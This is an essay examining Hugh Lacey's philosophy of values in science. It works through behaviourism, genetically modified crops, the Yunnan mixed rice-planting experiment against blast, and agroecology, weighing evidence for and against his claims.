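Control is a declared aim of behaviour analysis, the experimental science of behaviour associated with the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, whereas in physics one has to infer the influence of control values from budgets, institutions and habits of thought. John B. Watson had announced in 1913 that psychology's theoretical goal was to predict and control behaviour, and Skinner kept both aims. In his best-known kind of experiment, a hungry rat in a closed box presses a lever, and food arrives on a schedule set by the experimenter. Anything that closes the switch counts as a press. The experimenter counts presses and does not describe the rat as looking for food or expecting it. He learns how the rate of pressing depends on the schedule and can then use the schedule to raise or lower the rate.

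This research closely resembles Galileo's experiment. In both, the setting is closed off and the law serves as a set of instructions. Controlling behaviour need not be a social ideal, since a scientist may want to do it only to check that she has found the causes of the behaviour. But an institution that wants to manage people's conduct has an obvious reason to support the research.

Ignoring purposes leaves out more here than it did with the ball. A woman who marks a piece of paper and drops it into a box may be voting, and an observer who records only her hand movements would miss this. Lacey uses voting as an example of something that trained observers can report accurately and others can check, even though the report refers to an intention. Behaviour analysts can therefore be objective without excluding intentional descriptions. Oliveira recounts that Lacey spent an earlier phase of his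 career on a critique of behaviourism, and that the central questions of his later work on values grew out of it.

In 1999 Lacey named behaviourism as one of the viewpoints that people sometimes mistakenly build into their idea of what science is. He says a symptom of this mistake is that researchers assume the possibilities they have studied are the only ones. Suppose the staff of a psychiatric ward reward patients for making their beds, and more patients make them. The staff have learned something true about what people do under those conditions, but not what the same patients would do if someone gave them reasons or asked them how the ward should run.

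The values of technological progress give only limited support to extending control to people in this way. They concern natural objects, and people who hold them commonly regard human beings as rational agents who should deal with one another through dialogue, respect and care. Lacey thinks these people tend to overlook how often control over things depends on control over workers, for instance in factories and on farms. Even so, a person could admire what Galileo did with the ball, want much more technology of the kind it led to, and without contradiction object to how the staff run the ward.

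## Genetically modified crops: what one strategy reveals and leaves out

Lacey's main evidence against the beliefs behind the values of technological progress comes from genetically modified crops, which he also calls transgenics. Plant scientists make them by inserting genetic material, often from another species, into a crop's genome. His book *Values and Objectivity in Science* (2005) studies the dispute over them. He accepts what molecular biologists have established about these plants but denies that it shows whether farmers should grow them.

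Herbicide tolerance is the most common trait in commercial genetically modified crops, according to *Methods of crop improvement and applications towards fortifying food security*.

### One trait through the five moments

A herbicide that kills every weed in a field will usually kill the crop too. Glyphosate, which the American company Monsanto began selling as Roundup in the 1970s, is one such herbicide. It blocks EPSPS, an enzyme that plants need to make certain amino acids. *Methods of crop improvement* also describes how engineers solved this problem by giving the crop a gene for a form of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block. A gene of this kind comes from the bacterial strain CP4. Monsanto began selling soybeans with this trait in 1996. Farmers can spray the whole field after the soybeans come up, and only the weeds die.

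Agribusiness corporations largely chose the strategy at M1. Lacey holds that they introduced transgenics to increase their profits and control of the market, using research they had largely funded and directed. A company that made glyphosate had a particular reason to want tolerant crops, since it could sell the seed and the herbicide together. Molecular biology suited that purpose, and on Lacey's model the company did nothing improper by adopting it for commercial reasons. The company also relied on earlier research into genomes, which public bodies often fund without aiming at a product.

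At M2 the scientists chose which plants to modify and where to look for a suitable gene. They concentrated on crops with large markets, such as soybeans, maize and cotton, and found the CP4 bacterium in the waste from a glyphosate factory. A public institute concerned with hunger might have used the same techniques on cassava.

The claims to be judged at M3 were that plants with the gene survive doses of glyphosate that kill plants without it, and that they survive because the bacterial enzyme keeps working. Researchers can check both claims by spraying matched plants and measuring the enzyme's activity. Lacey regards such findings as impartial. A Brazilian peasant leader who wants Monsanto out of the country has as much reason to accept them as the company's shareholders do.

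At M4, commercial interests affected who could learn what. A patent makes an invention public but lets its owner decide who may use it. Lacey (2020), in *A View of Scientific Methodology as a Source of Ignorance*, complains that seed companies normally refused independent scientists the seed they needed for safety studies, and submitted their own risk studies to regulators as confidential documents. The sources he cites on access to seed date from 2002 and 2009. Monsanto relaxed its restrictions in 2010, so his complaint about access probably describes the early years better than the present.

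M5 involved several decisions by different people. Regulators had to decide whether to allow the seed, and *An Overview of Risk Assessment Procedures Applied to Genetically Engineered Crops* (Kareiva and Marvier, 2000) notes that commercial production prompted countries around the world to adopt procedures for making that decision. Farmers then had to decide whether to buy it. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* finds no consistent gain in yield from herbicide-tolerant crops. Farmers were attracted by cheaper and easier weed control, which left them and their spouses time to earn money elsewhere. A farmer who values free time may reasonably buy the seed for that reason alone, but her neighbours and the labourers she used to hire for weeding have no say in her decision.

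### Efficacy and legitimacy

Lacey calls an innovation efficacious if it does what its makers intend, and legitimate if people can also justify using it at M5. Legitimacy presupposes efficacy, because nobody has reason to plant a seed that does not work. In *Investigating the environmental risks of transgenic crops*, Lacey examines two further claims that a defence of the crops needs: that the risks are manageable and that there is no better way to farm. He thinks research on efficacy cannot establish either claim.

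"Harm" is not a term in molecular biology, so somebody has to judge which effects would be bad before anyone can measure a risk. In a standard risk assessment, as Lacey describes it, people first label certain possible effects as risks. Researchers then study, in the laboratory or in small field studies, how large and how likely those effects are and whether regulations could contain them. The researchers may measure impartially, but the list they start from expresses a value judgement, and so does the decision that studying the effects on it is enough.

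Contracts and prices can also cause harm, and biologists do not study them. If residues of the herbicide damage an animal's liver, a toxicologist can trace the cause, but no study of the plant would explain why a farmer who must buy new seed every year falls into debt. Lacey adds the risks that regulators will fail to enforce the rules for safe use, that rural workers will lose their livelihoods, and that a few corporations will gain control of the world's food supply.

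Even a harmless and profitable genetically modified crop might be worse than another method the farmer could have used. No study of the crop alone can rule this out, because the comparison also depends on how the other methods perform.

A good explanation of why something works can be mistaken for evidence that using it is safe. *Methods of crop improvement* explains that animals lack the chemical pathway that glyphosate blocks, and infers that glyphosate is harmless to them. The premise explains why glyphosate can't hurt animals in the way it kills weeds, but it doesn't rule out harm in some other way. Toxicologists can investigate that possibility by ordinary laboratory methods, so correcting the mistake doesn't require context-sensitive research.

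Regulators often start by presuming that genetically modified crops are safe. The US Food and Drug Administration expects that the substances a genetic modification adds to food will usually be the same as, or very similar to, substances already common in food. This is its version of the principle of "substantial equivalence", and Lacey objects that it leaves critics with a heavy burden of proof. *Regulating Genetic Engineering*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that companies describe their crops as nothing special when they discuss regulation, but as a radical innovation when they want legal protection. This second objection is weaker than it sounds, because a plant can be new enough to patent and still contain ordinary proteins, fats and carbohydrates. Researchers can test each variety to find out whether it does.

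Lacey has a more specific complaint about herbicide-tolerant crops. Farmers grow them with a herbicide, so people are exposed to both, but the health assessments behind decisions on modified crops rarely go beyond the risks of eating the new genetic material. Regulators assess the herbicide glyphosate separately, under pesticide rules. Lacey wants them to assess seed and herbicide together. Chemists and biologists could do much of that work with their existing methods.

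### The developers' question and Lacey's

In a 2014 interview with the journalist Flávia Dourado, published by Meckien, Lacey says that the question guiding the development of transgenics was which traits genetic engineers could give crop plants and which of those traits companies could exploit commercially. He thinks researchers should have started by asking which kinds of farming, in what combinations and with what local variations, could be sustainable, relatively free from harm and productive enough to feed the world for the foreseeable future, given workable ways of distributing the food. The kinds he would have them compare, which he calls the space of agricultural alternatives, include conventional, transgenic, organic, agroecological, subsistence and indigenous farming, as well as forms suited to cities.

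To deal with weeds in soybeans, an engineer with the developers' question looks for a way to make the plant survive a herbicide. A researcher with Lacey's question would compare herbicide-tolerant soybeans with crop rotation, mechanical weeding and plants that cover the soil between harvests, and would also try these methods in combination. Lacey does not rule out that tolerant soybeans might turn out best in some regions. He thinks companies have no interest in paying for such research because nobody could promise them beforehand that it would find any role for their product.

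Defenders of transgenics often argue that the world cannot be fed without them. In *Assessing The Value Of Transgenic Crops* (2002), Lacey treats this as a claim that researchers can investigate, and in 2020 he concedes that good evidence for it would justify giving the crops priority in agricultural policy, with suitable qualifications about risk. But the evidence would have to include research on other kinds of farming, because showing that a modified plant yields more than its parent does not show what a differently organised farm could produce.

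Lacey also separates producing enough food from feeding everyone. Farmers already grow enough for the world's population, but many people go hungry because they cannot buy food or grow their own. So a rise in output would not by itself show that transgenics reduce hunger. In 2006 he admitted that the evidence that agroecological methods could feed everyone was "less than compelling", and suggested that this might be due to a lack of research. He defended the more modest claim that people who are hungry now, and their descendants, may not get fed unless those methods are developed further.

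### What happened on farms

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim 2014) combined 147 studies of modified soybeans, maize and cotton. It included only studies with original data from farm surveys or field trials. On average, adopting the modified crops reduced chemical pesticide use by 37% and raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%.

These averages combine two very different traits, insect resistance and herbicide tolerance. Insect-resistant crops, known as Bt crops, carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produce a protein poisonous to certain insects. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports from the same meta-analysis that farmers used 41.7% less insecticide on insect-resistant crops. Herbicide-tolerant crops bring no consistent gain in yield, so the average of 22% is a poor guide to what a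 farmer can expect from tolerance alone.

Some of the best results come from small farms in poor countries. *An assessment of the linkages between GM crop biotechnology and climate change* summarises a randomised trial by Ahmed and colleagues of Bt brinjal, an insect-resistant aubergine, in Bangladesh. Yields rose by 20%, spending on pesticides fell by 38%, and the toxicity of the pesticides applied fell by 76%. Randomisation matters because farmers who choose a new seed for themselves may be richer or more skilled than those who do not. In Honduras, 84% of the farmers who grew Bt maize applied no pesticides, and their yields were 50% higher than those of conventional maize.

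Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that modified crops added $384.9 billion to farm incomes over those years, an average of $106 per hectare, and that farmers in developing countries received 52% of the gain. Higher yields and production account for 68% of it and lower costs for the rest. An earlier edition, *Farm income and production impacts* (Brookes, 2022), put the gain up to 2020 at $261.3 billion. These are gains to the farmers who use the crops, and judging legitimacy would also require knowing about losses to anyone else.

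*The impact of using genetically modified (GM) corn/maize in Vietnam* shows how much the estimated gain from a modified crop depends on what it is compared with. In 2019 Vietnamese farmers grew modified maize on 92,000 hectares, about a tenth of the national crop. The researchers estimated the gain in farm income at $17.95 million compared with the nearest conventional equivalents, and at $30.38 million compared with all conventional varieties. They also estimated that farmers needed 6.52 million fewer hours of labour, which saves time for families that weed their own fields but means lost wages for the labourers that families used to hire.

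A committee of the US National Academies produced the most prominent review of the risks. *Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate* reports that the committee found little evidence connecting modified crops with agronomic or environmental problems, although the effects differed greatly between settings. Lacey denies that scientists have reached a consensus on safety, as does *Regulating Genetic Engineering*. He adds that a consensus might reflect values that scientists share rather than good evidence. But he accepts that merely raising this possibility is not a responsible challenge, and that critics have to show that the evidence is inadequate, offer evidence or research proposals of their own, and explain why so many scientists still believe the crops are safe.

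Lacey's own evidence of harm to health is thin. He grants that independent studies have found nothing definitive, and some of the work he cites is controversial. One of his sources is the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini. A journal retracted Séralini's best-known rat study in 2013 because the results were inconclusive, and another journal republished it in 2014.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that opposition to these crops is largely European and that many people who speak for the world's poor are impatient with it. Lacey concedes that some opponents would reject the crops whatever the evidence. The opponents he defends belong mainly to rural movements in countries such as Brazil, many of which have ties to the international peasant network La Via Campesina. They use some biotechnology in their farming, but not transgenics.

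### Resistant weeds and the ownership of seed

Herbicide tolerance becomes less useful as weeds evolve resistance. Glyphosate kills most of the weeds in a field, but a few may survive because of a rare mutation, and their offspring fill the space. In 2000, four years after the first tolerant soybeans went on sale, scientists in Delaware identified glyphosate-resistant horseweed in soybean fields. Despite its reassuring findings, the National Academies' committee called the evolution of resistance a major agricultural problem.

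Weed scientists can explain the mutation behind herbicide resistance with genetics and chemistry. But how fast resistance spreads also depends on how many farmers spray the same herbicide year after year, which they do for reasons including prices, advice and lack of time. A one-season trial on a few plots would miss this problem, which appears only when the technology succeeds commercially.

*Production and characterization of homologous protoporphyrinogen IX oxidase (PPO) proteins* responds with crops that tolerate a different class of herbicides, and argues that farmers need new traits so that they don't rely too heavily on any single one. People who hold the values of technological progress expect to solve the problems of a technology with more technology. This sometimes works, but it can also create new problems. Monsanto developed soybeans that tolerate dicamba, an older herbicide that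 drifts easily. In 2017, the first season in which American farmers could legally spray new versions of it over these soybeans, the weed scientist Kevin Bradley estimated that dicamba had injured about 3.6 million acres of soybeans without the trait. Some farmers then had a reason to buy tolerant seed just to protect their crops from their neighbours' dicamba. Someone who tested the trait on an isolated plot could not have observed this.

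Experts disagree on whether herbicide tolerance has reduced herbicide use. The PPO researchers cite an estimate that it reduced use by 225,000 tonnes between 1996 and 2012. The agricultural economist Charles Benbrook calculated that it increased use in the United States by about 239,000 tonnes between 1996 and 2011. Such estimates depend on what farmers would have sprayed without tolerant crops, which nobody can observe. Weight is also a crude measure, because a kilogram of one herbicide may be much more toxic than a kilogram of another.

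Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought ordinary soybeans from a grain elevator, planted them, sprayed them with glyphosate and saved seed from the plants that survived. Monsanto sued him. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that buying patented beans does not give a farmer the right to grow new ones from them without permission. Sequencing the beans' DNA would not have revealed this legal restriction.

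But the restriction depends on the law and the owner, not on the inserted gene. The patent on the first tolerant soybeans expired in 2015, and breeders at the University of Arkansas have released a tolerant variety whose seed farmers may save. Farmers in Bangladesh can also save seed from the Bt brinjal varieties, which a public institute developed. Lacey wrote in 2012 that a transgenic seed can carry intellectual property rights while a "natural" seed cannot. But American law has allowed breeders to patent conventionally bred varieties since the 1980s, and farmers were buying new hybrid maize seed every year long before genetic engineering. Lacey is right that the effects of ownership need investigating, but it would be a mistake to treat them as effects of transgenics as such.

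The same point applies to gene-edited crops. Gene editing alters a plant's own DNA at a chosen place and need not add a gene from another species. In 2021 the Japanese company Sanatech Seed began selling a tomato it had edited to contain more GABA, a compound that may lower blood pressure. People who object to transgenics because of the foreign DNA may not object to this tomato. Lacey's questions about patents, alternatives and who benefits still apply, and gene-edited crops have not been on sale long enough for anyone to answer many of them.

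### Do crop scientists already study context?

The farm studies create a difficulty for Lacey. Klümper and Qaim would not have had 147 studies to combine if scientists had neglected the conditions in which people use modified crops. Researchers who record a household's earnings and working hours keep part of the social setting in what they study, so by Lacey's definition their strategy is at least partly context-sensitive. Regulators also review field trials. A critic could reasonably say that Lacey mistakes the way companies develop products for crop science as a whole.

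Lacey's fullest reply, in 2020, concerns the studies that regulators use. He thinks these studies are necessary and should be done well, but are not sufficient. Laboratory experiments and small field studies are short, and they cover only physical, chemical and biological mechanisms. Some harms take years to appear, while others grow with the area planted or arise because farmers do not follow the rules that regulators had in mind. Which risks a public authority ought to consider is a value judgement, and scientists have no special competence to make it. A defender who answers that regulators should consider only what "sound science" can measure, by which people often mean research under decontextualizing strategies, is making such a judgement. Chau adds that people who believe their own approach is value-free may dismiss other approaches as illegitimate for being openly guided by values.

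Resistant weeds and drifting dicamba support this reply, since both problems grew with commercial use. The reply is weaker against the farm surveys, which mostly measure benefits, because Lacey says he does not discuss benefits in the 2020 chapter.

Lacey could give a better answer by returning to his question about alternatives. The researchers in Vietnam compared modified maize with conventional maize, but not with a farm that controls pests by planting several crops together. Like most of the studies in the meta-analysis, theirs shows whether a trait is profitable for the farmers who adopt it. This is useful, and more than molecular biologists can find out, but it is still close to the developers' question.

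Lacey is therefore wrong if he means that agricultural scientists as a whole ignore context. He has a stronger case when he says that they seldom compare whole ways of farming, although there have been attempts. He cites the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development, in which several hundred experts reviewed the options for world agriculture and reported in 2009. Monsanto and Syngenta withdrew before it was finished, which fits his view that such research is not in the companies' interest.

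Lacey's question is also too large to answer completely, because no research programme could compare every combination of farming methods in every part of the world. If farmers had to wait for the answer, they could not legitimately adopt a new agroecological method either. Lacey says that risks should be assessed case by case, for each variety and environment, and alternatives could be assessed the same way. Over several seasons, an agricultural university could compare three or four ways of controlling weeds in one soybean region and record incomes, labour, debt, soil and exposure to herbicides. Such a study would help the region's farmers and regulators, even though it would not settle how to feed the world.

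Such a study would also have to consider the harm done by waiting. Lacey mentions that restricting a crop until more research is done would be costly for the companies that developed it, but it may also harm farmers. Aubergine growers in Bangladesh who had to give up the Bt varieties would go back to spending more on insecticides and spraying more toxic ones.

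## Mixed rice planting and agroecology: whether another strategy yields sound knowledge

In calling for research on other ways of farming, Lacey assumes that such research can produce theories that pass at M3. One of his examples is a rice experiment in Yunnan, China, which the plant pathologist Zhu Youyong and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2000. Lacey presented it in 2012 as an alternative to the kind of science that produces transgenic crops. Zhu's team explains the design and results in a chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy 2001).

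### The experiment in Yunnan

Rice blast is a fungal disease that attacks the leaves and the panicle, the branching head that carries the grain. It thrives in Yunnan's cool, wet climate. By the 1990s the widely grown hybrid rice had resistance genes and suffered little, but blast destroyed about 32% of the glutinous (sticky) rice crop. Farmers kept growing glutinous rice because families serve it at festivals and it sold for about twice the price of hybrid rice. Those who grew susceptible varieties sometimes sprayed fungicide three to eight times a season.

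In 1997 scientists from Yunnan Agricultural University and the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) began looking for ways to control blast by growing several varieties together. They considered mixing the seeds, but the farmers disliked the idea. They then planted different varieties in neighbouring small fields, but blast was still severe on susceptible varieties. Farmers in another village changed the design by planting one row of glutinous rice between every four rows of hybrid rice in the same field, and had far less blast. A few farmers in the area had been doing something similar, in irregular patterns, since about 1983.

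Zhu's team tested the farmers' pattern on 812 hectares in 1998, all the rice land in five townships, and on 3,342 hectares in ten townships in 1999. Farmers kept the hybrid rows at their usual spacing and added the glutinous rows between them. At 15 sites in the first year and 30 in the second, the researchers divided a field into three plots and planted one with the mixture, one with glutinous rice alone and one with hybrid rice alone. They recorded the percentage of panicle branches that the fungus had killed.

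In 1998 panicle blast on the glutinous rice was 94% to 99% less severe in the mixture than in the plots of glutinous rice alone, and the results for 1999 were similar. Blast on the hybrid rice was also less severe in the mixture, by 1% to 25% in the first year and by an average of 59% in the second. The mixed plots produced 0.83 to 0.92 tonnes more grain per hectare than hybrid rice alone. In 1999 farmers in the trial area sprayed no fungicide on the leaves or panicles, although the team warned that this might not be possible every season.

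According to Rice Today, IRRI's magazine, the published headline figures were 94% less blast and 89% more glutinous rice. The glutinous rice occupied only a small part of each field, so the total harvest rose much less.

Later field tests support the main result. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005) again found that mixing reduced blast on glutinous rice by more than 90%. For one of the original pairs of varieties, *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting* (2024) reports that a disease index for the glutinous rice fell from 6.36 to 1.97. The resistant hybrid rice showed no statistically significant change, so the benefit to it is less certain. Berkelaar (2004), in *Increased Yields, Less Disease*, reports that some combinations of varieties did not control blast at all.

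The study also could not measure how much extra protection farmers got because their neighbours were planting mixtures too. All the comparison plots were in townships where nearly everyone had planted mixtures, and the team had no similar townships without mixtures to compare them with. The plots therefore show only the effect of mixing within a field.

### How Lacey's summary differs

Lacey writes that the team planted two varieties in alternate rows, a high-yielding one that was susceptible to the fungus and a lower-yielding one that was not. He attributes the epidemic to hybrid varieties grown in monoculture. According to the team's chapter, however, the high-yielding hybrid was the resistant variety, and there were four or six rows of it for every row of the susceptible glutinous rice.

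In the experiment, a modern hybrid, which owed its resistance to breeders, protected a traditional variety. Lacey's version suggests the reverse, that a humbler variety protected the products of industrial plant breeding. The experiment is still evidence against relying on fungicide, but not against modern breeding.

He also says that the fungus had almost disappeared within two years, but it was still infecting the plots of glutinous rice alone, or the team would have had nothing to compare the mixture with. He says that yields were much bigger, but the gain of 0.8 or 0.9 tonnes is about a tenth of what a hectare of hybrid rice produced in the area. Lacey is right that fungicide use fell sharply and that farmers earned more.

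The evidence on earnings comes from another chapter of the volume that Mew and colleagues edited. In July 2000 Revilla and colleagues interviewed 104 farmers who had adopted the mixture and 30 who had not. The adopters had spent $10.50 per hectare on pesticides in 1999 and the others $42.92. The adopters' total yield was about 7% higher, and because glutinous rice is worth more, the value of their harvest was 14% higher. They also worked about 17 more days per hectare, since they had to transplant and harvest the two kinds of rice separately. After subtracting the cost of this labour, Revilla and colleagues estimated the net gain at about $320 per hectare.

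The farmers were not assigned to the two groups at random, so some of the difference may have existed before anyone mixed varieties. The gain could also shrink as more farmers adopted mixed planting, an effect that counts of diseased panicles could not have predicted. The price of glutinous rice fell from $487 a tonne in 1996 to $346 in 1999 as farmers grew more of it. Revilla and colleagues calculated that if it fell to the price of hybrid rice, the gain would shrink to $142.

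The practice spread quickly, reaching more than 200,000 hectares by 2002 according to *Feet of clay*, a blog post that says the only possible reason is that the method works. But local officials had set targets for the area planted, agricultural technicians had trained thousands of farmers, and television stations had shown clips about the method during commercial breaks. So the speed of adoption is weaker evidence that the method works than the comparison plots are.

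### Degrees of decontextualization

The experiment is hard to place in Lacey's scheme. The researchers measured kilograms and percentages, used comparison plots and tested the differences for statistical significance, as field scientists normally do. But they were studying a relation between neighbouring plants, which they would have missed if they had examined each variety separately.

Lacey says that the resistant rows act as a barrier to spores carried by the wind. Zhu, Fang and colleagues found evidence of another mechanism, which is that the mixture keeps the glutinous plants drier. These plants were 35 to 40 centimetres taller than the hybrids, and their panicles stood in drier air when they had shorter neighbours. At eight in the morning, humidity around the panicles reached 100% on an average of 20 days in the plots of glutinous rice alone and about 2 days in the mixture. Dew covered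 an estimated 84% of the leaf area in the glutinous plots and 36% in the mixture. The fungus infects wet leaves more easily, so the researchers think that drier plants were a substantial part of the explanation.

Another possible mechanism comes from molecular biology. The glutinous variety and the hybrids belong to different subspecies of rice, and *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* proposes that strains of the fungus adapted to one subspecies are less able to infect the other. In a mixed field, many spores would then land on plants they are less able to infect.

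These explanations refer only to moisture, spores and genes. A defender of decontextualizing strategies could say that Zhu's team applied such a strategy to a neglected problem, and so provided no evidence that any other kind is fruitful. This is a fair objection to resting Lacey's case on the experiment alone. He seems partly aware of the difficulty, since he distinguishes research based on sound ecological principles from research that also aims at social justice, and offers the rice experiment as an example of the former.

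Decontextualization comes in degrees, as other research on blast illustrates. In Thailand, Smitamana and colleagues sprayed spores on three-week-old rice seedlings, kept them moist for a week and recorded which resistance genes had protected them. They left out everything about a rice field except the plant and the fungus.

Rice breeders in Japan have had to take somewhat more into account. They made a set of nearly identical lines of the variety Koshihikari, each with a different gene for resistance to blast, a fungal disease. Farmers planted the mixture on 94,000 hectares in 2005. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how managers monitor which strains of the fungus are circulating in Niigata Prefecture and adjust the proportions of the lines in the mixture to match. The breeders kept the taste of Koshihikari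 constant because people prize it, and the managers have to treat the fungus as a population that changes in response to what farmers plant.

Zhu's team included still more of the setting, because it worked in farmers' fields with a planting pattern that farmers had designed. Revilla and colleagues added prices, labour and people's stated reasons for choosing a variety. Each of these groups included things the others left out, so it would be arbitrary to draw a single line between them and call only the work on one side context-sensitive.

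The human setting can determine what the problem is, even when the measurements are purely physical. A scientist who wanted only to reduce blast in Yunnan could have told farmers to stop growing glutinous rice, since the hybrid was already resistant. That advice would have been correct, but useless to people who wanted glutinous rice for their festivals. The experiment made sense because they wanted it enough to work harder to grow it.

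Lacey can accept that strategies differ by degree in how much of the setting they retain. His argument requires only that some worthwhile questions cannot be answered without more of the setting than the usual strategies retain, and that researchers who include it can still meet the ordinary standards at M3. He would have to drop the suggestion that every research project clearly belongs to one family of strategies or the other.

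### Agroecology

Agroecology is Lacey's main example of a context-sensitive strategy, and it goes well beyond what Zhu's team did. Researchers study the agroecosystem, which is a farm or farming region together with its crops, soil, insects, water and people. They ask how productive such a system can be while also sustaining the environment, preserving biodiversity, keeping the community healthy and giving local people more power over their lives. Lacey stresses that they study these things together, because a change that improves one may damage another.

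If agroecologists had studied the same Yunnan villages, they would have wanted the figures on blast and yield. They would also have asked whether the extra 17 days of work fell mainly on women, whether fish returned to the paddies once spraying stopped, where the seed came from, and who would suffer if the price fell. Some of the answers would have come from interviews or from several years of watching how people farm.

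By this standard, mixed planting is only a small step towards agroecology. The farmers who adopted it used as much chemical fertiliser as their neighbours and depended on the government for hybrid seed. Most did not connect using less pesticide with better soil or water. But farmers helped design the experiment, which is typical of agroecology, where researchers often draw hypotheses from what farmers know.

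Lacey (2014), in *Tecnociência comercialmente orientada ou investigação multiestratégica?* ("Commercially oriented technoscience or multi-strategy research?"), describes the value outlook that favours agroecology. He calls it the outlook of social justice, participatory democracy and sustainability. People who hold it put food security ahead of profit, want citizens to take part in decisions as well as vote, and care about the rights of marginalised people and future generations. They also value control over nature, but subordinate it to attitudes such as respecting and restoring natural things. Lacey treats this outlook as an ideal type, since actual movements rank these values differently.

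Agroecologists use many results from decontextualizing research, including, as Lacey mentions, knowledge of minerals, bacteria and soils. In Yunnan, Zhu's team screened 208 varieties with field and molecular data to find new partners for the mixtures. Gladieux, van Oosterhout and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive immune receptor repertoire diversity in disease-resistant rice landraces*, examined the genes of rice varieties that Yunnan farmers have maintained for generations. They found great diversity in the receptors the plants use to detect disease, and suggest that this may explain why traditional farming systems resist epidemics better. Farmers can benefit from that diversity without knowing about the receptors, but this knowledge can help breeders avoid destroying it.

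The performance of agroecological farming is hard to summarise because studies define it differently and many of the best data concern organic farming, which only partly overlaps with it. The ecologist Lauren Ponisio and her colleagues pooled 115 studies in 2015 and found that organic yields were about 19% lower than conventional ones. The gap narrowed to 8% or 9% when organic farmers rotated their crops or grew several together. In 2020 Giovanni Tamburini and colleagues combined 98 earlier meta-analyses of diversified farming and found that, on average, diversification improved pest control, soil fertility and biodiversity without reducing yields.

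How much farmers earn depends heavily on prices, as it did in Yunnan. David Crowder and John Reganold found in 2015 that organic farming was 22% to 35% more profitable than conventional farming when farmers received higher prices for organic food, but less profitable when they did not. In 2024, Laura Vang Rasmussen and colleagues compared 2,655 farms in 11 countries and found that those combining several kinds of diversification tended to do better both socially and environmentally, with food security among the clearest gains.

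These findings are good enough to reject the view that only decontextualizing research can produce useful agricultural knowledge. They do not show that agroecology could feed the world, and the lower yields of organic farming are a reason for caution. Someone who supports agroecology for the sake of social justice has to accept the evidence on yields as readily as the evidence on soil.

### Fruitfulness and neglected strategies

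A strategy has to be fruitful to earn continued support, and for this it needs theories that pass at M3. Success in practice is neither sufficient nor necessary for a theory to pass, since a method may spread because officials promote it, and a sound theory may have no use. One result is also not enough to make a strategy fruitful, because researchers have to keep finding things out with it, including things they did not expect when they began.

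The mixed-planting research meets this test well for its size. It began with a local practice, showed a large effect that later researchers also found, and led to further questions about humidity, fungal populations and the choice of varieties. Lacey makes a broader claim for agroecology, which he says is already well developed in Brazil. He also points to work in public health, forest management and archaeology, and insists that his argument depends on some context-sensitive strategies having proved fruitful.

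The test puts unfunded strategies at a disadvantage. Researchers without money, students or long-term field sites will publish little, and a funding committee may take their short record as proof that the approach does not work and refuse the money that would help them add to it. In 2019 the expert panel that advises the United Nations Committee on World Food Security reported an estimate that agroecological approaches received 1% to 1.5% of total agricultural and aid budgets. These budgets cover more than research, but the estimate suggests how unequal the test has been.

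Lacey responds that a lack of evidence for an alternative is not evidence against it when nobody has done the relevant research. This is true, but followers of almost any neglected idea could say the same. His 2012 list of farming methods that deserve comparison includes biodynamic farming, and some biodynamic farmers time their sowing by the moon and stars. The fact that they have never had a large grant is not enough reason to give them one.

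A reasonable funder would look for some sign of promise that is cheap to obtain. In Yunnan, the first sign was that a handful of farmers had less blast. The team then ran a trial in one village, and planted 812 hectares only after that. Many context-sensitive projects could start in the same way, with a practice that seems to work locally and a modest comparison to check it. This approach works better for questions that can be answered quickly. A village trial can show within a season that mixing varieties reduces blast, but researchers might need ten years to learn whether a way of farming restores the soil or keeps young people from leaving.

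Machinery and markets, as well as prejudice, help explain why mixed planting is neglected. In a *Nature* commentary on the rice experiment, Martin Wolfe asked why farmers did not use mixtures more widely and wondered whether the method was "just too simple". Lacey quotes the remark with approval. But the Chinese farmers harvested the rice by hand and could easily keep the two kinds of grain apart, as PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides, noted in its summary of the study. A farmer with a combine harvester cannot do so. Some wheat growers in the north-western United States avoid the problem by mixing varieties that they can harvest and sell together. The difficulty of profiting from a planting pattern that anyone can copy probably discourages companies from investing too.

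### Two directions for science

In his 2014 article Lacey argues that the usual picture of modern science is incoherent. According to this picture, scientists use decontextualizing strategies almost exclusively and still live up to the ideals of comprehensiveness, impartiality and neutrality. He reasons that if these strategies cannot deal with some phenomena, such as the long-term social risks of a new technology, scientists who use only these strategies will never investigate everything. And if the results mostly suit people who prize technological progress, the knowledge is not neutral.

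Lacey describes two coherent ways to continue the scientific tradition. One is commercially oriented technoscience, which continues to use decontextualizing strategies almost exclusively and gives up neutrality and comprehensiveness as working ideals. Its sponsors choose priorities to promote innovation, competitive advantage and growth. Many institutions count patents when they assess a scientist's productivity.

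Multi-strategy research keeps these ideals but does not rely exclusively on one kind of strategy. Its supporters would still fund molecular biology and physics, whose results they need and often admire. They would add context-sensitive strategies for questions that the strategies of those fields cannot answer, including whether an innovation that works is also legitimate. Lacey thinks commercially oriented technoscience endangers even impartiality when its advocates declare an innovation free of serious risk without using the strategies that could reveal the risk.

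The contrast leaves out a good deal of existing science. A public institute that develops an insect-resistant crop and lets farmers save the seed fits neither description, because it uses a decontextualizing strategy for people whom the market serves badly. Such institutes could make science somewhat more neutral without changing strategy, by choosing different objects at M2. Lacey's argument for more strategies is strongest where different objects would not be enough because the question concerns a community, a way of farming or a long-term social effect.

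On these questions, Lacey would make science more neutral by letting more values in at M1. If one outlook already influences which strategies receive support, asking everyone else to keep their values out leaves that influence in place. People who hold any viable outlook should have a chance to find out whether fruitful research could inform their practices, though some outlooks may turn out to have no fruitful strategy. Lacey therefore holds the ideal of neutrality provisionally and leaves it to long-term research to show how far science can approach it.

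### Limited money and who decides

Lacey concedes that there are too few trained researchers and too little money to investigate everything, so somebody has to set priorities. He would give priority to strategies that serve social justice, democratic participation and sustainability. He admits the irony of restoring neutrality by starting from such definite values.

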